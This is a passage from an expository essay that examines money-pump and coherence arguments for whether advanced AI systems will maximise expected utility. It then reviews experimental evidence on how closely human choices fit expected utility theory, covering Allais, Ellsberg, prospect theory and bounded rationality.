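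He argues that this policy protects an agent from every money pump for completeness. He also argues that it never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from its later choices to its earlier ones.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an agent turns down X and then faces a choice between Y and Z. The policy could conflict with its preferences only if, say, Y is worse than X, so that the policy forbids Y, and the agent likes Z even less than Y. By transitivity, Z is then also worse than X. An agent that could see that both later options were worse than X would have taken X instead of turning it down.

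An agent that can't see ahead may trade an egg for a closed box and find inside only two things it likes less than the egg, both of which the policy forbids it to take. Thornley answers that such a loss may be due to ignorance or poor reasoning rather than to gaps in the agent's preferences. This is a fair reply to the claim that gaps are irrational, but it is less reassuring about real machines, which will seldom know in advance every offer they will receive.

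### The theorems behind the argument

Thornley's main objection is that no theorem cited for the exploitability premise actually establishes it. Most of them never mention dominated strategies, and the ones that do leave out part of what the premise needs:

| Theorem | What it links | What the premise still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Four axioms on preferences, and maximising expected utility | Any link between breaking an axiom and losing out |
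| Savage; Bolker–Jeffrey | Other sets of axioms, and maximising expected utility | The same |
| Cox | Conditions on degrees of belief, and the laws of probability | Anything about preferences or losses |
| Dutch book arguments | Beliefs that break the laws of probability, and bets that lose for certain | Anything about preferences between outcomes |
| Complete Class | Policies that no other policy dominates, and maximising expected utility | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive |

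A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Yudkowsky imagines someone who thinks a coin is 60% likely to land heads and 70% likely to land tails. If she prices bets by her beliefs, she will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads and 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 on tails. She spends $1.30 and gets back $1 however the coin lands. This is a good reason to have consistent beliefs, but it doesn't settle how she should rank an egg and an album.

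The Complete Class Theorem, due to the statistician Abraham Wald, comes closest to what the argument requires. Suppose a farmer must choose a crop before she knows the weather. Wheat is worth 10 to her in a wet year and 0 in a dry one, sorghum is worth 0 and 10, and barley is worth 4 either way. Barley is dominated, because she could toss a coin between wheat and sorghum and expect 5 in any weather. Barley is also never the best crop, whatever probability p she gives to a wet year, because wheat has an expected value of 10p and sorghum 10(1 − p), and one of these is always at least 5. More generally, by the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every possible circumstance a probability above zero.

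But the example started with utilities of 10, 4 and 0. The theorem gives probabilities to an agent that already has utilities, and an agent with preferential gaps has no such numbers. Yudkowsky called Wald's theorem the real argument for expected utility and said he didn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. A footnote to his essay describes his own examples as "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist".

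One commenter on Thornley's post argued that the Complete Class Theorem, combined with an argument about exploitation, gives at least one coherence theorem. According to the commenter, anyone with circular preferences will pay to go round the circle. If an agent has no preference between two goods, an exploiter can swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a circle, and the agent has no reason to object. Thornley replied that an agent following his policy does object to some of those swaps.

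He also replied that preferences can avoid circles without being transitive. Gustafsson gives an example. A coffee drinker who cares only about taste can't distinguish one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, so he is indifferent between the options in each pair. But he can distinguish one from three, and he prefers three. His preferences violate transitivity, but they don't form a circle that a dean could exploit.

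Gustafsson makes a circle of preferences by adding small sums of money. Suppose the drinker is indifferent between three lumps and two, and between two and one. He will then prefer two lumps and a cent to three lumps, and one lump and two cents to two lumps and a cent. If he cares enough about sweetness, he will also prefer three lumps to one lump and two cents, which completes the circle. A cent is enough to settle a case of indifference but would not settle a preferential gap, so Gustafsson's argument for transitivity assumes completeness, as do his arguments for independence and continuity. According to Thornley, Omohundro's original argument went wrong by ignoring completeness and treating the absence of circles as if it were a full ranking.

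Another commenter thought that an agent with one gap would hardly differ from a maximiser. Thornley answered that an agent can have any number of gaps and still avoid dominated strategies, and that one with many gaps might behave very differently from a maximiser. He conceded that the most powerful agent anyone could build may well be close to an expected utility maximiser. He was disputing the claim that the threat of money pumps would turn a powerful agent that wasn't a maximiser into one.

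### A stronger pump for completeness

Gustafsson believes that he can force an agent with gaps to pay. In his scheme the dealer makes up to four offers for the egg, and leaves as soon as you accept one:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

If you refuse all four offers, you keep the egg for nothing, but if you are cautious and reason backwards from the last offer, you pay $1 to keep it. At the fourth offer you have no preference, so you might keep the egg or you might take the album and pay $1. At the third offer, accepting gets you the album for free. Refusing might get you the album at a cost of $1, and can't get you anything you prefer to the free album, so you accept. The second offer is therefore a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, and you might choose either. At the first offer,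 paying gets you the egg minus $1. Refusing might leave you with the egg minus $2, and can't get you anything you prefer to the egg minus $1, so you pay the dollar.

The argument rests on ten principles. The disputed one is that what is rational at any point depends only on the options you still have. Thornley's policy breaks this principle, because under it you also consider options you no longer have. For example, you won't take the album minus $1 at the fourth offer if you refused the free album at the third, and you won't pay $2 if you refused to pay $1. You can therefore safely refuse the first offer.

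Gustafsson discusses agents who stick to a plan as long as they don't prefer to leave it, and objects that it is hard to see what would be irrational about leaving. By the fourth offer, the agent can no longer get the free album, so it is unclear why it should matter that they could once have had it.

I doubt that question would trouble a machine's designers much. Gustafsson concludes that rationality requires complete preferences, and to support that conclusion it is enough that abandoning the policy at the fourth offer would not be irrational. The coherence argument needs a different conclusion, that advanced machines will have complete preferences. A machine that remembers what it has refused and acts on that memory loses nothing by doing so and keeps its dollar.

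For the continuity axiom, Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump. Suppose an agent will accept no risk of a catastrophe, however small, for the sake of a better prize. It will pay a cent to avoid a 10% risk of the catastrophe, and the same cent to avoid a risk of one in a trillion. The cent buys a reduction in risk that the agent cares about, so the loss is not certain, though paying it may look foolish. So even if every other money pump works, an agent can violate one of the four axioms without following a dominated strategy.

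### Agents as committees

Some systems have gaps in their preferences because they are made of parts with different preferences. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a two-member committee that orders pizza and changes its order only if both members agree. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. Starting from plain cheese, they will agree to add either topping, and from either topping they will agree to have both. But they will never swap one topping for the other. Nobody can exploit the committee through a series of trades, because no trade it accepts leaves any member worse off.

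Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, showed that this applies to far more than committees. Each option gets one score per member, so plain cheese is (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushrooms (0, 1) and both (1, 1). The committee prefers one option to another when the first scores at least as high for every member and higher for at least one. Any set of preferences without circles over finitely many options fits a committee of this kind, if the committee has enough members. His main real example is a financial market. Competition among traders removes easy profits, yet a market in general has no utility function, because what it will trade depends on how wealth is spread among the traders, and that depends on past trades.

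An agent that can't be money-pumped can still be wasteful. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023), the speaker who defends the coherence argument concedes that "you can't pump money out" is not enough to give a system a utility function, and that the system must also not pass up free money.

The pizza committee can do that. Suppose a shop will, with equal probability, offer the committee either four slices of pepperoni for one of mushroom or four of mushroom for one of pepperoni. Each member values only slices of their favourite kind, at one unit each. If the members wait to see which offer comes, the one who would lose a slice will block it. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each can expect to gain 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 slices of their favourite kind.

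Wentworth considers this kind of bargain in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which revisits his earlier conclusion and argues that agents with incomplete preferences can gain by completing them. A committee that made every such bargain would become an ordinary expected utility maximiser. It would maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities, for the same reason that the farmer's undominated crops maximised a weighted sum over wet and dry years.

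This is a better argument than the pumps, because the committee gives up something that all its members want. But it works only if the members strike the bargain before they know which offer is coming and the loser cannot back out afterwards. If the trades were four slices for five, the bargain would leave each member half a slice worse off on average, and they would rightly refuse it. Thornley also points out that gaps can extend to gambles. Someone undecided between a career in accountancy and one in music may be just as undecided between accountancy and a gamble that almost certainly leads to music but has a small chance of accountancy with an extra dollar of salary. Offering that person the gamble as a bargain would not resolve their indecision.

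### Independence and what might have happened

Yudkowsky builds a separate money pump for agents that violate the independence axiom, using two choices adapted from the economist Maurice Allais. The first is between $1 million for certain (1A) and a 90% chance of $5 million (1B). The second is between a 50% chance of $1 million (2A) and a 45% chance of $5 million (2B).

Many people choose 1A ($1m for certain) over 1B (a 90% chance of $5m), but 2B (a 45% chance of $5m) over 2A (a 50% chance of $1m). If winning nothing has utility 0, the first choice requires u($1m) > 0.9u($5m). The second requires 0.5u($1m) < 0.45u($5m), which doubles to u($1m) < 0.9u($5m) and contradicts the first. Choosing both 1A and 2B violates independence because 2A and 2B are the same gambles as 1A and 1B, with a 50% chance of getting to play.

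Yudkowsky puts such a person in front of a switch set to A and tells her he will toss a coin. On heads she gets nothing, and on tails she plays 1A or 1B, depending on the switch. Before the toss she is in effect choosing between 2A and 2B, so she pays a cent to move the switch to B. The coin lands tails. Now she is choosing between 1A and 1B, so she pays another cent to move the switch back to A.

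If she thinks ahead, she will keep the first cent, because she can see that she would only move the switch back. But she can still be exploited if the switch starts at B and someone offers to weld it there for a cent. She knows that if she refuses and the coin lands tails, she will move the switch to A. Refusing therefore amounts to choosing 2A, and she prefers 2B minus a cent. She pays for the weld, although she could have had 2B for free by leaving the switch alone.

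Both versions assume that once the coin lands tails, she stops caring about heads. An agent could instead use its initial probabilities to choose a whole plan, then follow it whatever it observes. Decision theorists call this updateless choice. Before the toss, she most prefers the plan of leaving the switch at B. After tails, she still evaluates that plan as a 45% chance of $5 million, so she leaves the switch alone and pays nobody. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) uses this kind of agent to argue that dropping independence does not necessarily make an agent exploitable, and that the agents most content with how they choose may be ones that break the axiom.

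She does have to turn down a guaranteed million after tails, which she would have taken if it had been offered on its own. Whether that is a loss depends on when she judges it. Before the toss she wanted this plan, and no other would have served her better. Gustafsson would call the heads result a sunk cost, as he does the free album, and say that it should no longer affect her choice.

It can be reasonable to care about what might have happened. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, which Gustafsson discusses, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and to Benjamin, but she prefers tossing a coin to either. This violates independence, which implies that a mixture of two equally good options is exactly as good as each. When the coin favours Abigail, the mother gives her the treat and sees no reason to toss again.

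Gustafsson replies that a treat won fairly is a different outcome from a treat handed over unfairly, and that if we count them separately, the mother obeys the axiom. The same method let a utility function fit any behaviour, so he counts two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. It can be rational to care about fairness but, in his view, not about having once been able to get a free album.

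Updateless choice makes it safe to break independence but gives no positive reason to do so, since an agent that obeys the axiom can stick to its plans just as well. Other departures from expected utility have also been criticised. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking*, argue that under very general conditions, anyone who treats bets with unknown odds differently from bets with known ones can be money-pumped.

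### Whether advanced machines would avoid every pump

The avoidance premise would be doubtful even if every broken axiom exposed an agent to some pump. The philosopher Adam Bales argues against it in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025). He grants that developers, market competition and AI systems themselves will do much to make machines competent, and that this will remove some exploitable behaviour, but he doubts that removing all of it would be worthwhile.

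Company boards are under heavy pressure to decide well, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three projects Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, by two votes to one each time. Companies still use majority voting, presumably because people rarely exploit these cycles to take their money, or because its advantages outweigh the risk.

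An agent vulnerable to a money pump loses nothing until someone uses one against it. The exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to trade. Someone who meets these conditions can usually exploit the agent more easily through fraud, threats or better knowledge of the stock market, and even perfectly consistent preferences don't protect against those. Teaching the agent about finance might therefore do more good than making it satisfy the axioms.

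Choosing as if to maximise expected utility over a detailed picture of the world is also computationally intractable. Self-improvement, the process Omohundro relied on, raises another problem. Suppose an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is designing its successor. To make the successor consistent, it must drop one of these preferences, for example by having the successor prefer A to C. The successor will then use resources to exchange C for A, which is a change for the worse by the designer's own preferences.

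Avoiding money pumps does not make an agent a maximiser, either. In *On Money Pumps* (2001), the economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden showed that behaviour can break the usual axioms and still be impossible to pump. For example, a collector might refuse to sell her mug for less than $8 but, when she has no mug, refuse to pay more than $4 for one. Anyone who trades a mug back and forth with her loses at least $4 a round.

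No utility function over mugs and money fits her choices. When she has the mug and $10, she refuses to sell the mug for $7, so she must like a mug and $10 at least as much as no mug and $17. When she has no mug and $16, she refuses to buy one for $5, so she must like no mug and $16 at least as much as a mug and $11. Because she prefers $17 to $16, she would then have to prefer a mug and $10 to a mug and $11, which contradicts her preference for more money.

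Bales ends with the weaker prediction that pressure to be competent will make advanced AI behave somewhat more like an expected utility maximiser, mostly in situations that it meets often and where someone is likely to exploit it. A machine that trades with people all day might become very hard to exploit, yet still have incomplete or cyclic preferences that its trades never test.

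## How well the assumption describes people

Economists developed expected utility theory with people in mind, and it describes them best in a loose form, in which people want certain things and take some account of what they must give up to get them. This is enough to predict that drivers will buy less petrol when the price goes up, and that sales staff who start earning commission will tend to sell more.

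Such predictions can also come true without anybody maximising. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker pointed out that even shoppers who choose at random will buy less of a good when its price rises. If many shoppers each split £12 at random between apples and buns, they spend an average of £6 each on apples. That buys six apples at £1 each, but only three at £2. Demand falls because the same money buys fewer apples. To find out whether people maximise, researchers therefore have to look at individual choices.

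Practice makes those choices more orderly. In an experiment published in 2003, the economist John List gave people at a sports-memorabilia show one of two collectibles of similar value, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. About half should have swapped, since about half would have received the one they liked less. Inexperienced collectors mostly kept what he had given them, but experienced dealers swapped nearly half the time.

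### Budgets in the laboratory

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested 1,182 Dutch adults over the internet. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts by picking a spot on a line on a graph. The line's slope, which changed from round to round, set the price of points in one account relative to the other. Only one account paid out, and each had an even chance of being that one. At the end, the experimenters paid each person for one random round, at €0.25 a point.

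Each round is a budget, like the shopper's money for apples and buns, so the critical cost efficiency index applies. The average score was 0.881, so the average participant chose like a maximiser who wastes up to 12% of the budget. In the appendix, Choi and colleagues report that 22.8% of participants had no violations and 45.2% scored above 0.95. Simulated participants who picked random spots on the lines averaged 0.659. Silverman (2015), one of the co-authors, reports in a set of slides that the median among real participants was 0.930 and the tenth percentile was 0.676, so the least consistent tenth did little or no better than the average random chooser.

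Among 517 households, those where the person who handled the finances scored one standard deviation higher on the test also had about 18% more wealth, after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics. Choi and colleagues concluded that the test measures a general ability to make good decisions.

Later evidence makes that doubtful. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, gave a similar test to 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain and compared the results with two years of their meat and vegetable purchases. The average score was about 0.94 in both settings, but a customer's score in one did not predict her score in the other. The researchers also compared the consistency of each person's choices with that of the same spending shares shuffled among her budgets. By that standard, 77% of customers were approximate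 maximisers in the experiment, but only 23% were in the supermarket. Changing tastes may explain some of the difference, since a customer's score falls if she wants stew in January and salad in July, even though she may choose well in both months.

Someone who follows a poor rule can also score highly. A person who puts every point in the first account, whatever the prices, gets a perfect score of 1, even though she often buys the more expensive of two equally likely prizes. Choi and colleagues checked for this by adding a copy of each person's choices with the accounts swapped, since a sensible person has no reason to favour either account. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

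### Friedman's defence

Presumably none of the Dutch participants worked out a utility function before clicking. Milton Friedman argued that this doesn't matter in a 1953 essay that became the best-known statement on method in economics. Picchio sets out his examples in *When the “Realism of Assumptions” Mattered*. An expert billiard player makes the shots she would make if she knew the mathematics of angles and collisions and could do the sums instantly. The leaves on a tree grow roughly where they would if each leaf had calculated how to get the most sunlight. Both hypotheses are false as descriptions of what happens inside the player or the leaf, but both may predict well. Friedman held that a theory should be tested only on the phenomena it was designed to predict, so he thought it was beside the point to ask business owners whether they consult schedules of marginal cost.

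In *Why Look Under the Hood?* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman replied to this defence of treating people as if they maximised utility with a comparison to buying a used car. The buyer wants a car that will run safely and cheaply, but a road test isn't the only evidence of whether it will. Looking at the engine may reveal how the car will behave on roads that the test didn't include.

According to Picchio, Friedman did the same thing himself in his 1968 presidential address to the American Economic Association. In the 1960s, economists relied on the Phillips curve, a pattern in which unemployment was low when inflation was high. The curve had predicted well, and governments hoped to lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Friedman argued that inflation raises employment only while workers mistake higher wages for higher buying power. Once they expect the inflation, unemployment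 returns to its old level and the inflation remains. Inflation and unemployment then rose together in the recession of 1973–75, as he had predicted. His forecast succeeded because he had examined the workers' beliefs, which were irrelevant by the standard in his essay.

Friedman's defence also takes it for granted that the predictions succeed. In some simple choices, they don't.

### Allais and Ellsberg

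Yudkowsky's money pump with the switch used an adapted version of the choices that Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s to challenge the theory's supporters. In the original choices, restated here in dollars, someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets. You choose first between A and B and then, separately, between C and D.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
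| A | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| B | nothing | $5m | $1m |
| C | $1m | $1m | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5m | nothing |

Many people choose A, because it makes them rich for certain, and D, because 10% is nearly as good a chance as 11% and the prize is much bigger. Suppose that a utility function u fits both choices. Choosing A over B requires

u($1m) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u($5m) + 0.89u($1m),

and taking 0.89u($1m) from both sides leaves

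0.11u($1m) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u($5m).

Choosing D over C requires

0.90u(0) + 0.10u($5m) > 0.11u($1m) + 0.89u(0),

and taking 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves

0.01u(0) + 0.10u($5m) > 0.11u($1m).

The two results contradict each other, so there is no such function. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of u, so caution about money cannot explain the choices, however strong it is. In the table, A and B give the same prize as each other on tickets 12–100, and C and D also give the same prize as each other. Without that column, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D, and under the independence axiom the column should make no difference.

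The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tried a version with smaller sums in a 1979 paper. Of 72 people, 82% preferred a certain 2,400 Israeli pounds to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. But 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. Most of the 72 people (61%) made both popular choices.

Chen and colleagues cite recent work that treats such choices as noise or error, and some of them surely are. But random error of a constant size can't produce this result. The gap in expected utility between the safer and the riskier option is the same in both problems, so a maximiser who made such errors should take the safer option equally often in each. Instead, 82% of these people took it in the first problem and 17% in the second.

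Someone who makes Allais's choices may still have ordinary beliefs about the odds. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that no set of beliefs can explain. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You choose whether to bet $100 on drawing a red ball or a black one, and then whether to bet $100 on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow". Most people prefer red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second.

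Every winning bet pays the same, so an expected utility maximiser picks the bet she thinks more likely to win. Betting on red over black implies that P(red) > P(black). Betting on "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" implies that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), so P(black) > P(red). No probabilities satisfy both inequalities, so an observer cannot infer probabilities from these choices in the way Savage's theorem was supposed to allow. People seem to be choosing the bets with known odds, which are 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for "black or yellow".

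### Small bets and large ones

Many people would turn down a coin toss that loses them $100 or wins them $110. Expected utility theory explains this caution by assuming that u curves, so that each extra dollar adds a little less utility than the one before. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that this explanation has absurd consequences. If someone with such a utility function would refuse that bet at every level of wealth, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum. *Anomalies in expected utility theory*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of a gain of $1 billion.

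The proof needs only arithmetic. Let D be the utility of the last $100 she owns. She refuses the bet, so the next $110 is worth at most D to her. Now suppose she had that $110. She would still refuse the bet, so the $110 after that is worth no more than the last $100 of the first $110. Since later dollars are worth no more than earlier ones, that $100 accounts for at most 10/11 of the value of the whole $110. The second $110 is therefore worth at most (10/11)D, the third at most (10/11)²D, and so on. However many of these she adds up, the total is less than

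D × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11D.

As she loses money, each further $100 is worth at least as much to her as the last. Ten of them are therefore worth at least 10D, and because she would also refuse the bet at each lower level of wealth, the same kind of reasoning raises this to about 14D. Losing $1,000 would lower her utility by more than any amount of money could raise it.

Versions of Rabin's theorem that cover only a limited range of wealth still give extreme results, so the problem remains even if a millionaire would accept the bet. The more likely source of the problem is the assumption that people value their total wealth. If they care instead about winning or losing today, they can refuse small bets without refusing every large one. Rabin's theorem doesn't rule out a function that scores gains and losses, but such a function may give the same final wealth different scores depending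 on where the person started.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky built this dependence into prospect theory, which they published in 1979 and revised in 1992. Take an option that pays x with probability p and otherwise changes nothing, for someone with wealth W. The two theories evaluate it as

- expected utility: p × u(W + x) + (1 − p) × u(W)
- prospect theory: w(p) × v(x).

The value function v scores changes from a reference point, usually what the person has now. In the 1992 version, a gain of x is worth x^0.88 and a loss of x is worth −2.25x^0.88, so a loss counts more than twice as much as an equal gain. The weighting function w replaces each probability with the weight people seem to give it. With the 1992 estimates for gains, a 1% chance counts as about 5.5%, and a 99% chance as about 91%.

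These changes explain the choices over 2,400 and 2,500 pounds. If v(2,400) is 1, v(2,500) is about 1.037. When an option has several possible gains, the 1992 version gives the best one the weight of its probability, which is 0.334 for the 33% chance of 2,500. The next gain gets the weight of the probability of winning at least that much, 0.912 for 99%, minus the 0.334 already used, which leaves 0.578. The gamble therefore scores 0.334 × 1.037 + 0.578, or about 0.92, less than the 1 for the certain 2,400. In the second problem, the 33% chance of 2,500 scores 0.346, more than the 0.339 for the 34% chance of 2,400. Going from certainty to 99% lowers the weight by about 0.09, but going from 34% to 33% lowers it by only about 0.005.

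The theory also avoids Rabin's conclusion. Ignoring the probability weights, since the odds are even, someone with these values refuses to risk $100 to gain $110 but will risk $1,000 to gain a little over $2,500. The theory does less well on Allais's problem, where the stakes are millions. With the same numbers, option B scores about 1.49 and the certain million scores 1, so the theory predicts that people will gamble. Tversky and Kahneman had estimated those numbers from bets of a few hundred dollars.

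The clearest evidence for a reference point comes from another pair of problems in the 1979 paper. Kahneman and Tversky told one group to imagine that they had just received 1,000 pounds and could choose between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000. 84% took the certain 500. They told a second group to imagine that they had received 2,000 and had to choose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000, and 69% gambled. Both groups were choosing between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with 1,000 or 2,000.

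These findings have held up. In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues published a repeat of the 1979 study with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. The results matched the originals on 94% of the items, though the effects were often smaller. Of the 13 contrasts that the theory rests on, 12 replicated.

It's less clear what the weights represent. People who learn the odds by trying a gamble many times tend to give rare outcomes too little weight, the opposite of what they do with written odds. Chen and colleagues mention that the weights may come from the difficulty of valuing a lottery. The economist Ryan Oprea tested this in 2024 by asking people to value boxes of money that paid a lottery's average payout for certain. They made much the same mistakes as with real lotteries, although the boxes carried no risk. Critics answered that many of his participants had misunderstood the task,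 and that those who understood it did much better with the boxes.

Prospect theory and most of its competitors modify expected utility theory by relaxing the independence axiom. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people depart from expected utility mainly by violating independence. Each participant made 50 budget choices, dividing tokens among three accounts that were equally likely to pay out. The researchers measured how well each person's choices fitted some utility function, then one that also respects dominance, then expected utility. Respecting dominance means never preferring a lottery that offers a worse chance of reaching some sum and no better chance of reaching any other. In this experiment, a person violates dominance by buying more of an expensive account than of a cheaper one.

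63.1% of the participants scored above 0.95 for consistency with some utility function, 28.0% with one that respects dominance, and 16.1% with expected utility. For 85.1% of them, the gap between perfect consistency and the dominance score was larger than the gap between the dominance score and the expected utility score. Most theories that relax independence, including the 1992 version of prospect theory, still require a consistent ranking that respects dominance, so they can explain only the second gap. Allais's problems expose violations of independence, as he intended, but in a broader set of choices most of the departure from expected utility comes from inconsistency or violations of dominance.

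### Choices that take time

Unlike expected utility theory and prospect theory, decision field theory predicts how long someone will take to decide and explains why she might choose differently when she meets the same problem again. The psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published it in 1993. In their theory, the chooser's attention moves among the possible results. Whichever result she is thinking about adds support to an option, and she chooses an option when its lead reaches a threshold.

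Suppose that option A wins 200 if it rains and loses 200 if it stays dry, while option B loses 500 if it rains and wins 500 if it stays dry. The chance of rain is 60%. A is worth 40 on average and B is worth −100, so a maximiser of average winnings always takes A. In a simple version of decision field theory, the chooser thinks about rain 60% of the time, and each such moment adds 700 to A's lead. Each moment spent thinking about dry weather takes 700 off. Her threshold then determines both how well and how quickly she chooses:

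| Lead needed to decide | Chance of choosing A | Average number of moments |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 60% | 1 |
| 2,100 | 77% | 8 |
| 7,000 | 98% | 48 |

Someone might use the low threshold to choose lunch and the high one to choose a house. Habit can be represented as a head start for the usual option. If she usually picks B and it begins 700 ahead, her chance of choosing A falls from 77% to 61% at the middle threshold, but only from 98% to 97% at the high one. We should therefore expect people in a hurry to stick to what they know more often than people with time to think. The full theory also weights earlier and later thoughts differently, and lets possible losses attract more attention as the decision gets closer.

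Kaj Sotala's *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* (2010) used decision field theory to argue against ascribing utility functions to people. Sotala granted that an "insanely complex" utility function could model a person's preferences, but so could infinitely many other models, and we should choose between them by how useful or misleading they are. He thought utility functions suited the design of AI systems because we want those systems to be predictable and have stable preferences, unlike people. He quoted the philosopher Tim van Gelder's complaint that utility theories leave out where wants come from, how they change and what happens during deliberation. Decision field theory models deliberation but, as Sotala admitted, it too treats the value of each result as fixed.

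Several commenters replied that simple utility models still predict behaviour. One pointed out that microeconomics correctly predicts that higher prices reduce demand and rent caps cause shortages, and doubted that a model tested on artificial laboratory tasks would predict real-world behaviour better. Another thought that utility theory was clearly false as a description of people, but that its competitors seldom improve predictions enough to justify their complexity. Sotala agreed that a utility function is sometimes a useful simplification.

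The commenters' examples are mostly about markets, and Becker's random shoppers show how little we can learn about people from the markets they shop in. A cap on rents can cause a shortage whether or not any tenant has a utility function. Sotala said he had mainly been thinking about people's values. If you want to give someone what she wants, it matters a great deal whether she has stable preferences, and you can't learn that from a good forecast of rents.

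### Limited thinking

Sotala also conceded that wandering attention and thresholds might just be how an agent copes when it can't calculate everything. In 1955, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon had started from that same limit when he proposed replacing the all-knowing chooser of economics with one of limited knowledge and ability. This approach is now known as bounded rationality. Such a person sets a standard for what is good enough and takes the first option that meets it, rather than comparing every option. Simon called this satisficing.

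Someone selling a house might satisfice by accepting the first offer that meets a standard she has set. Say one offer arrives each week, equally likely to be anything from £200,000 to £300,000, an offer lapses if she refuses it, and each week on the market costs her £2,000. If she accepts the first offer of at least £250,000, she will on average wait two weeks, sell for £275,000 and clear £271,000 after costs. Her best standard is £280,000, with which she will on average wait five weeks, sell for £290,000 and clear £280,000. A satisficer with the right standard therefore behaves just like a maximiser who counts the cost of waiting. But to find that standard she would have to know the range of offers and solve the problem, which Simon argued people usually can't do.

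Savage had a similar worry about his own theory. Taken to its extreme, it requires a person to choose one plan for her whole life after imagining everything that might happen, and he thought this ridiculous. He meant the theory for "small worlds", in which a person can list the relevant acts, states and results. The cook with the doubtful egg is in a small world as long as she ignores everything beyond the omelette, but someone choosing a career is not. Savage admitted that he had no rule for deciding what could safely be left out. Restricting the theory to small worlds excuses people for not maximising over a lifetime, but not for their failures in the laboratory, because Allais's hundred tickets and Ellsberg's urn are both very small worlds.

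### Counting the cost of thinking

Resource-rational analysis brings maximisation back by including the cost of thinking. The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, who set out the approach in 2020, ask which way of deciding would be best for a mind with limited time and computing power. The best method m is the one that maximises

expected utility of the choices m produces − cost of using m.

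This is close to Russell's bounded optimality, but as a theory of people.

Researchers can measure the computation a decision takes in several ways. Naudé describes one from information theory, in which an agent starts with default probabilities of choosing each option and can shift them only as far as its computing limit allows. With two options and no initial leaning, a limit of one bit is enough for the agent to choose the better option every time. With about half a bit, it can choose the better option at most 90% of the time. An outside observer would see the other choices as mistakes, even though the agent is following the best policy available to it.

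The approach has also made testable predictions. People who estimate a quantity by adjusting from a starting number usually stop too soon, which leaves their answers too close to that number. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues treated each adjustment as taking time and predicted that people would stop when another one wasn't worth it. This bias should therefore be larger when people are charged for time and smaller when they are charged for errors. The researchers found both effects in experiments published in 2018.

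The new formula still requires maximising, but over ways of thinking instead of choices. Finding the best way to think is usually harder than the original problem, and the time spent finding it should also count against the result. Like Friedman's billiard player, people might have good methods without working them out, because they learned them through practice or inherited them. They would then be as-if maximisers in how they think, though not always in what they choose. We have to check case by case whether practice and evolution produce such methods.

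The added term could also make the theory impossible to refute. *Altruism and morality* (2025), an essay on utility maximisation, argues that the ordinary assumption is already "strictly unfalsifiable", because if someone takes $4 when she could have had $5, an economist can always suppose that she enjoys losing or likes to see others win. A cost of thinking would be another convenient explanation, since every mistake saves some thought. The essay overstates the problem with the ordinary assumption. Once an experimenter has fixed what the options are, utility maximisation rules out many patterns of choice, and 83.9% of the participants in the study by Dembo and colleagues produced at least one of them. But the essay is right that the assumption rules out nothing without further assumptions, and the same is true of the cost of thinking.

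A resource-rational explanation can be tested by separately measuring how much the person values the time and effort it says they saved. Suppose a woman rents the first flat she sees. The explanation might be that another viewing would have taken a Saturday, which was worth more to her than the chance of a better flat. If she regularly works Saturdays for £100, and similar flats nearby were £50 a month cheaper, that explanation is doubtful. An economist could still defend it by assuming she has an unusual hatred of viewings, but then she should also be willing to pay to avoid them, which someone could test by offering her the chance.

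## What evolution maximises and whether animals choose as if maximising

Biologists make two claims about maximising. The first is that, over many generations, natural selection tends to increase some measure of fitness in a population, where fitness is an organism's or type's expected success in leaving descendants. The second is that an individual animal chooses as if it were maximising a utility function. Either could be true without the other. Selection may have improved the steering of moths for millions of years, but a moth will still circle a lamp. A rat that always takes the sweetest drink on offer maximises sweetness, but it would starve if that drink were always sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories.

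### What selection increases

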